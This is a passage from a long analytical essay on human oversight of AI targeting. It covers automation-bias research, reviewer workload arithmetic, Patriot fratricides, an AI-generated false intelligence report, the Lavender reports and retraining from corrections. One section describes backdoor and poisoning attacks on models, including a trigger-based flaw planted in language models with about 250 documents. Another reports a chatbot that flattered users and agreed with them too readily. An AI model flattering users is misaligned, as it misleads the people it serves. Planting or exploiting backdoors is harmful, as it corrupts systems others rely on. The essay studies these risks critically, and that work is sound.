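The participants were not soldiers, and nobody would die if they were wrong, although the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians and of the damage left by a drone strike. The task also gave them a reason to defer to the robot, because they had only a faint memory of the picture once it had gone, whereas a drone operator can usually look again. The experiment is therefore better evidence about hurried decisions based on poor information than about the decisions of an analyst who has a clear image and ten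 minutes to study it.

Knowing something about AI does not reliably protect people from automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst and others from an algorithm, and they could change their answer. The researchers varied how competent they said the analyst or algorithm was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make some operators more trusting, but the study cannot show this because it only compared people who already differed in knowledge. The respondents were also members of the public answering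 a survey, not operators at work.

Published experiments with serving targeting crews are rare, so the best evidence on trained people comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right only about 20 per cent of the time, and even the most experienced were right only about 45 per cent of the time.

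Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for those who received sound advice. The training therefore did not fully prevent bad advice from worsening the doctors' diagnoses, but the trial cannot show how much the training helped because every doctor had taken it.

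Both medical studies used far more wrong suggestions than an armed force would tolerate in a fielded system, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Real stakes might make people more careful, but also more reluctant to overrule a machine that is usually right.

The wider research is more mixed than these results suggest. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", cites Vaccaro and colleagues' survey of over a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, including in decision tasks. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better alone and improved it when the person was.

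This gives some support to Hua's worry about overrides. But the result is an average over mostly civilian tasks, so it cannot show whether the worry applies to the drone. The drone may be better than its operator at finding vehicles in general but much worse at recognising canvas-covered civilian trucks.

### How long a reviewer has

Suppose a decision-support system proposes 1,000 targets and ten people review them. The number is realistic. According to Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. Each reviewer takes 100 targets. If they have 24 hours, the time for each target is

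24 × 3,600 ÷ 100 = 864 seconds

or a little over 14 minutes. If the commander wants the list within an hour, it is 36 seconds. The first figure is generous, because it assumes that all ten people work for 24 hours without sleeping. If each works one eight-hour shift, they have 288 seconds per target, less than five minutes.

A reviewer with 14 minutes could compare the picture with older ones, check when someone last confirmed the entry, and call a nearby unit. In 36 seconds, a reviewer can read the entry and look at the picture once. That may be enough to spot a tractor that the model has called a tank, but not to discover that the army left a building last week, because nothing in the picture would look wrong.

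Now suppose that 100 of the 1,000 proposals are wrong. The reviewers catch 30 of them and also reject 45 sound ones by mistake. They approve 925 targets, of which 70 are wrong:

70 ÷ 925 = 7.6 per cent

Without any review, 10 per cent of the targets would have been wrong. The reviewers have prevented 30 wrongful attacks but approved the other 70. To bring the share of wrong targets below 1 per cent without rejecting any additional sound targets, they would have to catch 92 of the 100 wrong ones.

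A commander might tell the reviewers to be more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed partly to study radar operators, separates a person's willingness to raise an alarm from the ability to tell two things apart. It measures the ability as

d′ = z(share of wrong targets rejected) − z(share of sound targets rejected)

where z converts a share into a distance along the bell curve. The reviewers reject 30 per cent of the wrong targets and 5 per cent of the sound ones, so d′ = −0.52 − (−1.64), or about 1.12. If they become suspicious enough to catch 60 of the wrong targets and their ability stays the same, the formula predicts that they will also reject about 19 per cent of the sound ones.

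| Review | Wrong targets caught (of 100) | Sound targets rejected (of 900) | Targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| As in the example | 30 | 45 | 925 | 7.6% |
| More suspicion, same ability | 60 | 174 | 766 | 5.2% |
| Better ability, no more false rejections | 60 | 45 | 895 | 4.5% |

More suspicion among reviewers does not halve the share of wrong targets. The force also now loses 174 sound targets, so the commander will soon press the reviewers to relax. To recognise wrong targets better, the reviewers need something they do not have yet, such as more time, a second source or knowledge of the district.

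A more accurate model would leave fewer errors to find, but people overlook rare things more often. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects, much as airport screeners search for weapons. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Improving the model would still be worthwhile, because if only 10 of the 1,000 targets were wrong and reviewers missed 30 per cent of them, three would get through, compared with 70 in the example. But the reviewers would contribute less to that result, and they would often miss the last few errors that a commander relied on them to catch.

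### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Unlike the participants in the experiments, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system had military training and real lives at stake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot classified radar tracks by rules that engineers had written, not with a learned model. But its crews, like the supervisor of a weapon that learns, had to notice that the label on the screen was wrong.

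On the night of 22 to 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004), the symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They had about one minute to decide. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did, killing both men in the Tornado.

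The British inquiry attributed the shooting to factors other than carelessness. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover the many types in service around the world, although Iraq's forces posed a much narrower threat. The crew had trained mainly to recognise generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew little about other air traffic. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. But they could not know that, and waiting would have been fatal if the aircraft had really been a missile.

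On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot fired a missile at the radar and damaged it, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how the operators lost control of that engagement. Their screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battery was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby, so it could not fire. A commander ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The system then fired by itself, and its missiles hit the Hornet. The Tornado's crew died because people believed a wrong label, whereas the people involved in the Hornet's case apparently did not realise that readying the launchers would amount to a decision to fire.

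The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 war. It reported that the system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, when delay can be deadly. But Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that the some 60 Patriot units in the region had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Over one million observations, an error rate of 1 in 500,000 is enough to produce two shootings of friendly aircraft.

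An operator under those conditions sees almost only correct labels. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied Patriot crews after the war. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recounts a general asking how a crew can stay alert through almost 24 hours of boredom and then perform in one minute of panic. Hawley doubts that people can do this for long. He also criticises a culture of uncritical trust in the system, and training that drilled routines without building the expertise to question them. He argues that a system supervised by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

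The Army could respond with better training, and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Neither measure would have given the first crew more than a minute to decide. A better identification system or a working data link might have protected the Tornado more reliably than a more sceptical operator, because either would have given the operator a reason to doubt the symbol.

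### The false report about a Chinese ship

People with more time can still miss an error when they cannot see where a conclusion came from. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

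*US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (Raw Story, 2026), which summarises CNN's account, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked an AI chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, a newsletter article by Brittiney V (2026), adds that the chatbot had combined public shipping data with secret intercepts, and that the analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report. If that is right, officers higher up the chain of command received the conclusion in a format they had learned to take as a sign that it had been checked.

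The military planned to intercept the ship. According to CNN's account, reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the identification was wrong. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

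The account rests on anonymous sources. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* notes that CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The article credits the analyst with finding the mistake, whereas the passage from CNN credits officials. Nobody has explained publicly what made them look again, which is the detail a force would most need to repeat the success.

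Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias. The description fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without enough checking. It is a worse fit for the officers who planned the boarding, because they may have thought they were trusting a colleague. A warning about over-reliance on AI would not have helped someone who did not know AI was involved. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder for them to see where the data came from.

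Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and let them consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to answer some questions wrongly. In the first of three studies, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points over working alone when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 points when it was wrong. People who used the chatbot were also more confident, even after it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback improved performance but did not remove the effect. The puzzles were short and the participants were not analysts, but an analyst who is more confident in a wrong answer will probably write a more persuasive report.

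Human review stopped the boarding because preparing to board a ship takes time and someone went back to the evidence behind the report. An operator who has 36 seconds to approve an entry on a target list has no time to check the evidence. The Pentagon is also creating more cases like this for reviewers to catch. The Jerusalem Post quotes a January 2026 strategy memo that sets a goal of giving all three million of the Pentagon's military and civilian staff access to leading AI models.

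On 16 September, two days before CNN's report, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Congress heard warnings about the same weakness. The official hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that they told the commission human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch campaign for stricter rules, so their concern was to be expected, but anyone can check it by dividing the hours available by the number of targets.

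A bill before the House of Representatives would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). If a similar rule had covered the ship report, someone would have had to check the cargo without the chatbot, perhaps by asking a specialist to read the manifest. The rule would be harder to follow where each source already depends on software. If one model finds a truck in a drone picture and an analyst confirms it from a list that another model compiled, the check looks independent but may repeat the first error. Officers would also have to know which reports contain AI-generated conclusions. In the ship's case, they found out almost too late.

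### Training, interfaces and independent first judgements

Telling operators about automation bias is easy, and the European Union's AI Act relies partly on it. The Act, which does not cover military systems, requires suppliers of high-risk AI to enable the people overseeing it to remain aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider this inadequate because the bias also has organisational and motivational causes. A reviewer who understands automation bias but has to review 100 targets an hour will still approve many without checking them.

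Practice with failures seems to help more. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail. Some participants still followed a wrong diagnosis. For the drone, instructors could insert canvas-covered civilian trucks into training missions and show operators afterwards which boxes they had wrongly accepted. This prepares operators for errors the instructors know about. It may also make them more watchful in general, but a laboratory study of 24 students is weak evidence that they would stay watchful after months of correct labels.

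*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer such errors in a simulated flight task when they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Jensen and Sharp's proposed penalties, which would apply only to unjustified overrides, could increase these errors.

Interface designers can slow people down at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several designs in an experiment with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the suggestion did. Participants rated the most effective designs worst, so operators may well push to have such safeguards removed.

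Reporting an error also has to be easy. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct each error they flagged became less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An operator who must redraw the box and fill in a form for every misidentified truck has a similar reason to let some pass. Project Maven's single "train AI" button made reporting easier because it left the relabelling to other staff. Participants in the study who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably than those who favoured it, which suggests that a commander should consider who reviews the outputs as well as how they do it.

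Having reviewers make their own judgement first looks the most promising for targeting, because the machine has not yet influenced them. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, asked people to judge whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice misled people more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards.

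But Holbrook's participants also judged first, and most still gave way when the robot disagreed, so the first judgement has to affect what happens next. In the drone's case, the operator could first see the vehicle without its box or score and record "civilian truck". If the model then classified it as an army transport with a score of 0.91, the software would hold the attack and send the picture to a second person, who would see neither opinion, rather than just letting the operator change the answer. The operator could still be wrong, and the hauliers would be no safer if both people knew only army vehicles. But agreement between the model and two people who had looked separately would be much stronger evidence than one person's approval after seeing the box.

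If the first look takes one minute per target, ten reviewers need 100 minutes to get through 1,000 targets, not counting the time to resolve disagreements. A commander who wants the list approved within an hour would have to find more reviewers, shorten the list or skip the first look.

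## Does a human correction repair the model?

An operator who vetoes a strike on a civilian truck saves the driver but leaves the model unchanged. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people halt or override single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they study many outputs and then recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system. Supporters of continuous supervision need both kinds, and they assume that retraining will remove an error once someone notices it. Retraining often does, but it can also move the error to another type of vehicle or hide it from the people who check the result.

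### How a correction enters a model

After the operator rejects the box, a labeller records the picture as "civilian", which the software stores as 0 (an army transport would be 1). During retraining, the model gives the picture its usual score of 0.91. With the most common measure of error for such models, the push on the weights is proportional to

score − label = 0.91 − 0 = 0.91

This pushes the score down strongly. If the labeller had wrongly entered "army transport", the difference would be −0.09, and training would raise the score slightly.

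One picture rarely settles the matter, because the old pictures push back. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 pictures of canvas-covered vehicles that look alike to the model, 910 with the label "army" and 90 with the label "civilian". Training reaches its lowest error when the score equals the share of army labels, which is 0.91. If developers add k correctly labelled pictures of civilian trucks, the score becomes

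910 ÷ (1,000 + k)

A single veto lowers it to 0.909. The developers need 138 new pictures to bring it below the attack threshold of 0.80.

That would protect the hauliers, but it would also lower the score of real army transports under canvas. Retraining separates the two only if the pictures show a difference the model can learn, such as chassis shape. If they do, fewer pictures may be enough. If the camera cannot show any difference, more labels will not help, and the force needs another sensor or source of information.

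### Wrong labels

If labellers mistake one in five of the new civilian trucks for army transports, the developers need 184 pictures instead of 138. Scattered mistakes like these slow a correction but do not prevent it. Consistent mistakes are worse, because if labellers call every truck with a dark green cover military, each new batch of pictures reinforces that rule in the model.

Wrong labels are common even in data researchers use to compare models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used datasets. Because these were test data, the errors could make a worse model score higher than a better one.

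One remedy is to have software flag suspicious labels for people to recheck. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2025), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues used several language models to flag doubtful labels in established text datasets. They found many errors, and correcting them raised models' measured performance. A force could do the same with vehicle pictures, but the flagging software must not share the bias of the model under repair. If both have learned that canvas means "army", the software will not flag labels that repeat this mistake.

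### Feedback only from attacked targets

Labels also depend on which cases people investigate. After an attack, investigators may find out what the drone hit. Nobody investigates a vehicle that scored 0.60 and drove on, so if it was a camouflaged troop carrier, the training data never includes a correction. And if investigators record a destroyed civilian truck as a successful strike, the truck enters the training data as an army transport.

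Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) studied a similar loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Software sent police to districts where they had previously discovered crime, and they discovered more crime there because they were present. In the researchers' mathematical model, patrols kept returning to the same district regardless of the true crime rates. The loop weakened when the researchers gave less weight to crimes in districts police were already likely to visit.

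It would help to check a random sample of the vehicles the drone ignores. If it passes 20,000 vehicles without drawing a box, analysts could study the video of 200 of them. Each stands for 100 vehicles, so three army transports in the sample would suggest about 300 missed ones. This takes analysts' time but endangers nobody. Checking for wrongful attacks is harder, because someone has to establish who was in the truck, and Kwik's doubts about how closely armed forces examine their strikes apply here too.

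### Loss of earlier skills

Even with perfect labels, teaching the drone about canvas-covered trucks can make it worse at recognising livestock lorries. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

Developers can limit forgetting by mixing old pictures with the new ones, so that training penalises any loss of an earlier skill, but a force that bought its model from a company may not have the old pictures. The training method also affects forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a model a new task. Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, caused less forgetting than training on supplied answers, even when both reached the same skill on the new task. The further an update moved the model's behaviour from where it started, the more the model forgot. The experiments used language models and a simulated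 robot arm, so the result supports small, targeted updates in general but does not show how much a vehicle classifier would forget.

### Deliberate corruption of the data

An enemy that knows a force retrains its model on battlefield pictures can try to influence what the model learns, without breaking into a computer. For example, it could drive army transports with civilian markings past the cameras until labellers have recorded enough of them as civilian to affect the retrained model.

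An enemy with access to the training data could do more. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a model to classify stop signs as speed limit signs when they carried a particular sticker. The model worked normally on ordinary signs, so routine tests would not have revealed the problem. The researchers then took a model trained on American signs with a hidden flaw of this kind and retrained it on Swedish signs. The flaw survived, and average accuracy fell by 25 per cent when the trigger sticker was present.

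More training data may not dilute such an attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a flaw in language models of very different sizes, although the largest had trained on far more text. The flaw was a harmless one that made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase.

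Removing the effects of corrupted data after training is hard. Several methods try to make a trained model "unlearn" particular examples without starting again, but Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that the methods they tested did not remove the effects of poisoned data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, found that even retraining from scratch usually works only if developers have identified most of the corrupted examples. A force therefore has good reason to record where every picture came from. If one source turns out to be compromised, the developers can discard everything it supplied and retrain from a version of the model that predates it, although they will lose some good pictures as well.

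### Reviewers who learn the model's mistakes

Retraining on operators' corrections works only if the operators still judge independently of the model. In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this with three experiments in which people classified images of tissue samples for signs of a fictitious disease. Some had help from an AI system that was consistently wrong about one type of image. After the researchers took the system away, these people still made its mistake more often than those who had worked without it.

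The participants knew nothing about the disease beforehand. A soldier who has driven army trucks for ten years may be harder to mislead about trucks. But an operator who learned the job by watching the drone's boxes is in much the same position as the participants, and might label a canvas-covered truck "army" even when the drone shows no box. The next version of the model would then be trained on that label as if it were independent evidence.

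Bias can also grow as it passes between people and an algorithm. In *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) showed people sets of 12 faces and asked whether they looked happier or sadder on average. People chose "sadder" slightly too often, about 53 per cent of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers chose it 65 per cent of the time, and new participants who worked with this algorithm became more biased. But working with an accurate algorithm improved people's judgement.

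The practical remedy is to take some labels from people who have never worked with the model and see each picture without the model's score. Supervisors can test these newcomers and the regular operators on pictures of trucks that a patrol has identified on the ground. If the operators label 95 per cent of ordinary trucks correctly but only 70 per cent of canvas-covered ones, while the newcomers label 90 per cent of both correctly, the operators have probably picked up the model's bias. Supervisors should then keep the operators' recent labels out of the training data until someone has checked them.

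### When a better model misleads its operators

Experienced operators learn where a model is weak. An update can make that knowledge outdated, as Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). In their experiment, people worked with an AI adviser and learned when to trust it. The researchers then replaced it with a more accurate adviser that made mistakes in cases where the old one had not, and the teams' performance fell.

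Suppose the old version of the drone's model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 boxes, all of them on canvas-covered trucks. The operator knows this, checks every canvas cover and catches 90 of the mistakes. The new version makes only 60 mistakes in 1,000 boxes, 20 on canvas-covered trucks and 40 on livestock lorries. The operator still checks the canvas covers and catches 18 of the 20, but has never had reason to doubt a box around a livestock lorry and approves all 40. The model's accuracy has risen from 90 to 94 per cent, but the number of mistakes the operator misses has risen from 10 to 42.

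Bansal and colleagues measure this danger with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Here it is 860 ÷ 900, or 95.6 per cent. The other 4.4 per cent accounts for nearly all the mistakes that now get through. The researchers also changed the training procedure to penalise new mistakes more heavily than old ones. On data about criminal reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, developers could use this to give up a little accuracy for a more compatible update. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) later applied the idea to language models, and up to 40 per cent fewer answers went from right to wrong after an update.

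A force that cannot retrain for compatibility can still warn its operators. Testers would find the 40 lorries when they compare the old and new versions before release, and the operator could practise on them before the next mission.

Human feedback can make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o chatbot that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Standard tests and trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. An operator's approval has the same weakness when used as a training label, because the operator may approve a recommendation for being convenient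 or familiar rather than correct.

### What a threshold can fix

Commanders who cannot wait for retraining may change the confidence threshold instead. Suppose a model looks for members of an armed group in a population of 1,000,000, of whom 10,000 are fighters. Another 2,000 are civil-defence workers, such as firefighters and rescuers, whom the developers mislabelled as fighters during training. The remaining 988,000 are other civilians.

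At a low threshold, the model flags 80 per cent of the fighters, 80 per cent of the mislabelled workers and 1 per cent of the other civilians. At a high threshold, it flags 50, 50 and 0.1 per cent of these groups, respectively. The last row of the table shows the results at the high threshold after developers correct the labels and retrain the model, assuming it still flags 5 per cent of the workers because their phone records resemble those of fighters.

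| Version and threshold | Fighters flagged | Civil-defence workers flagged | Other civilians flagged | Share of flags that are right | Workers' share of wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, low threshold | 8,000 | 1,600 | 9,880 | 41.1% | 13.9% |
| Wrong labels, high threshold | 5,000 | 1,000 | 988 | 71.6% | 50.3% |
| Corrected labels, high threshold | 5,000 | 100 | 988 | 82.1% | 9.2% |

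Raising the threshold cuts wrong flags from 11,480 to 1,988, and even civil-defence workers are flagged less often than before. But a worker goes from being 80 times as likely as another civilian to be flagged to being 500 times as likely. The higher threshold removes most of the wrong flags with low scores but leaves those with high scores, which only the new labels address.

Raising the threshold also increases the number of missed fighters from 2,000 to 5,000, so a commander who is short of targets has a reason to lower it again.

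An accuracy check might not reveal the problem. If the reviewers use the same definition as the people who labelled the training data, they will count the 1,000 flagged workers as fighters. They will then report that 85.9 per cent of the flags (6,000 of 6,988) are correct, when the true figure is 71.6 per cent.

### Lavender

The numbers in that example are invented, but the mislabelled civil-defence workers come from reports about Lavender, a system that Israel's military has used in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, is based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as a decision-support system that helped to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad for air strikes. They said it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they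 were to be a militant. Four of the officers said it had marked some 37,000 people.

Some evidence for the scoring doesn't depend on the officers. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre, introduced as "Col. Yoav", described a system that compared people with known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions. The claims about how officers used Lavender after October 2023 come from anonymous testimony.

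The claim about training labels comes from one anonymous source who had worked with the data science team. The source said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil-defence workers. The source expected the model to pick out more civilians because it had learned to treat these employees' communication patterns as suspicious.

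Taylor Kate Woodcock, an international lawyer, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published an analysis of Lavender in June 2026. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, Rehak says that the system uses positive-unlabeled learning. Developers supply a list of confirmed militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, and the software measures how closely each person resembles those on the list. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, set out when this gives a correct probability. If the list contains a random share c of all militants, then

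probability of being a militant = probability of being on the list ÷ c

If the officers are right, Lavender's list was probably far from random. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, yet most of the people the system marked were supposedly junior.

This kind of learning also makes corrections harder because its basic form has no label for confirmed civilians. If an analyst finds a civil-defence worker on the list of militants, removing the name helps, but it moves the worker into the unlabelled majority, which still contains thousands of undiscovered fighters. Developers could add a separate list of confirmed civilians, but there is no public evidence on whether Israel did. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of any process for correcting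 the model while it was in use.

According to B., the threshold did change. Officers were under constant pressure from their superiors to supply more targets, and on days without enough, they attacked people with lower ratings. B. also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to produce civil-defence personnel and police officers as targets. One anonymous officer is the only source for this account of the threshold, but an episode from the first days of the war makes the pressure plausible. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an opinion essay in +972, repeats an Israeli newspaper's report that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had hit 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had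 attacked 15,000.

Abraham's sources said that intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people about two weeks into the war, found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, and then received approval to use the lists widely. If the implied 10 per cent error rate held for all 37,000 marked people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. For a sample of 300, the sampling error would be only about 3.4 percentage points either way. But the figure is weak evidence of accuracy in later weeks if the threshold kept moving, since accuracy changes with the threshold. "Affiliated with Hamas" is also broader than "member of its military wing", so if the staff counted civil-defence workers as affiliated, the check repeated the mistake in the labels.

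B. also said that approving a junior target took about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the military wings have no women. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a civilian man. Even if developers had fed every rejection back into the model, it would have learned almost nothing about male rescuers. B. still defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

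### Israel's denial and later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a 2024 statement to the Guardian, which also published the officers' claims. The IDF denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

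The IDF and the officers are partly addressing different questions. The IDF describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they say happened in the first weeks of the war. Staff under pressure can reduce an examination to 20 seconds even when a directive requires it to be independent. But the officers cannot show how common this was, because they worked in particular units and readers cannot check who they are.

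Later reports have not settled the dispute. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A Washington Post investigation, summarised by The Jerusalem Post in December 2024, described a debate among senior IDF officers about the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether recommendations received enough scrutiny. According to the version in the NZ Herald, the IDF told The Washington Post that its tools had, "if anything", reduced harm to civilians and made the process more accurate.

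In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA*, named after a Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, renewed attention to the subject. Abraham and Szor (2026) explain in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and concealed their identities. They had already published some of this testimony in earlier articles, so the 24 may overlap with the six officers of 2024. The IDF replied that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. According to *אחרי תגובת צה"ל* in the Israeli newspaper Maariv, the Guardian, which co-produced the film, answered that its investigation also drew on classified documents and more than 100 sources. Those documents could settle questions that testimony cannot, particularly if they include thresholds or training lists.

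The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* makes the fair point, in the military's favour, that being marked by Lavender did not automatically lead to an attack. Even according to the 2024 article, a strike still depended on an assessment of collateral damage. But that assessment estimates how many bystanders a strike would kill, and cannot reveal that the intended target is a civilian.

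In its fuller rebuttal on 1 October, the IDF said that AI had never independently selected targets and that Lavender was a database to assist analysts, not a list of approved targets (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). In the points Ben Kimon quotes, the IDF does not repeat its 2024 claim that it has no system that tries to predict who is a militant. The IDF also said that it assesses the results of its strikes, including unintended harm to civilians, and that these assessments had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents and provided "a basis for lessons learned". It did not say whether any of those lessons had changed a label, a threshold or a rating in Lavender.

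## Do corrections reach the system that makes the recommendations?

Sometimes the mistake is in the records, not the model, as with the army yard that a haulage company had taken over. An analyst may notice the change and record it correctly, but the yard will still appear on next month's target list if the note never reaches the database used to produce the list. Supporters of continuous supervision assume that an organisation will pass a correction from the person who sees an error to the system that repeats it. An American strike on a school in Iran provides the most detailed public evidence on that assumption.

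### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school is less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, and its building once belonged to the base. Satellite pictures show that a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). The school also had its own entrance and a public website with photographs of its pupils.

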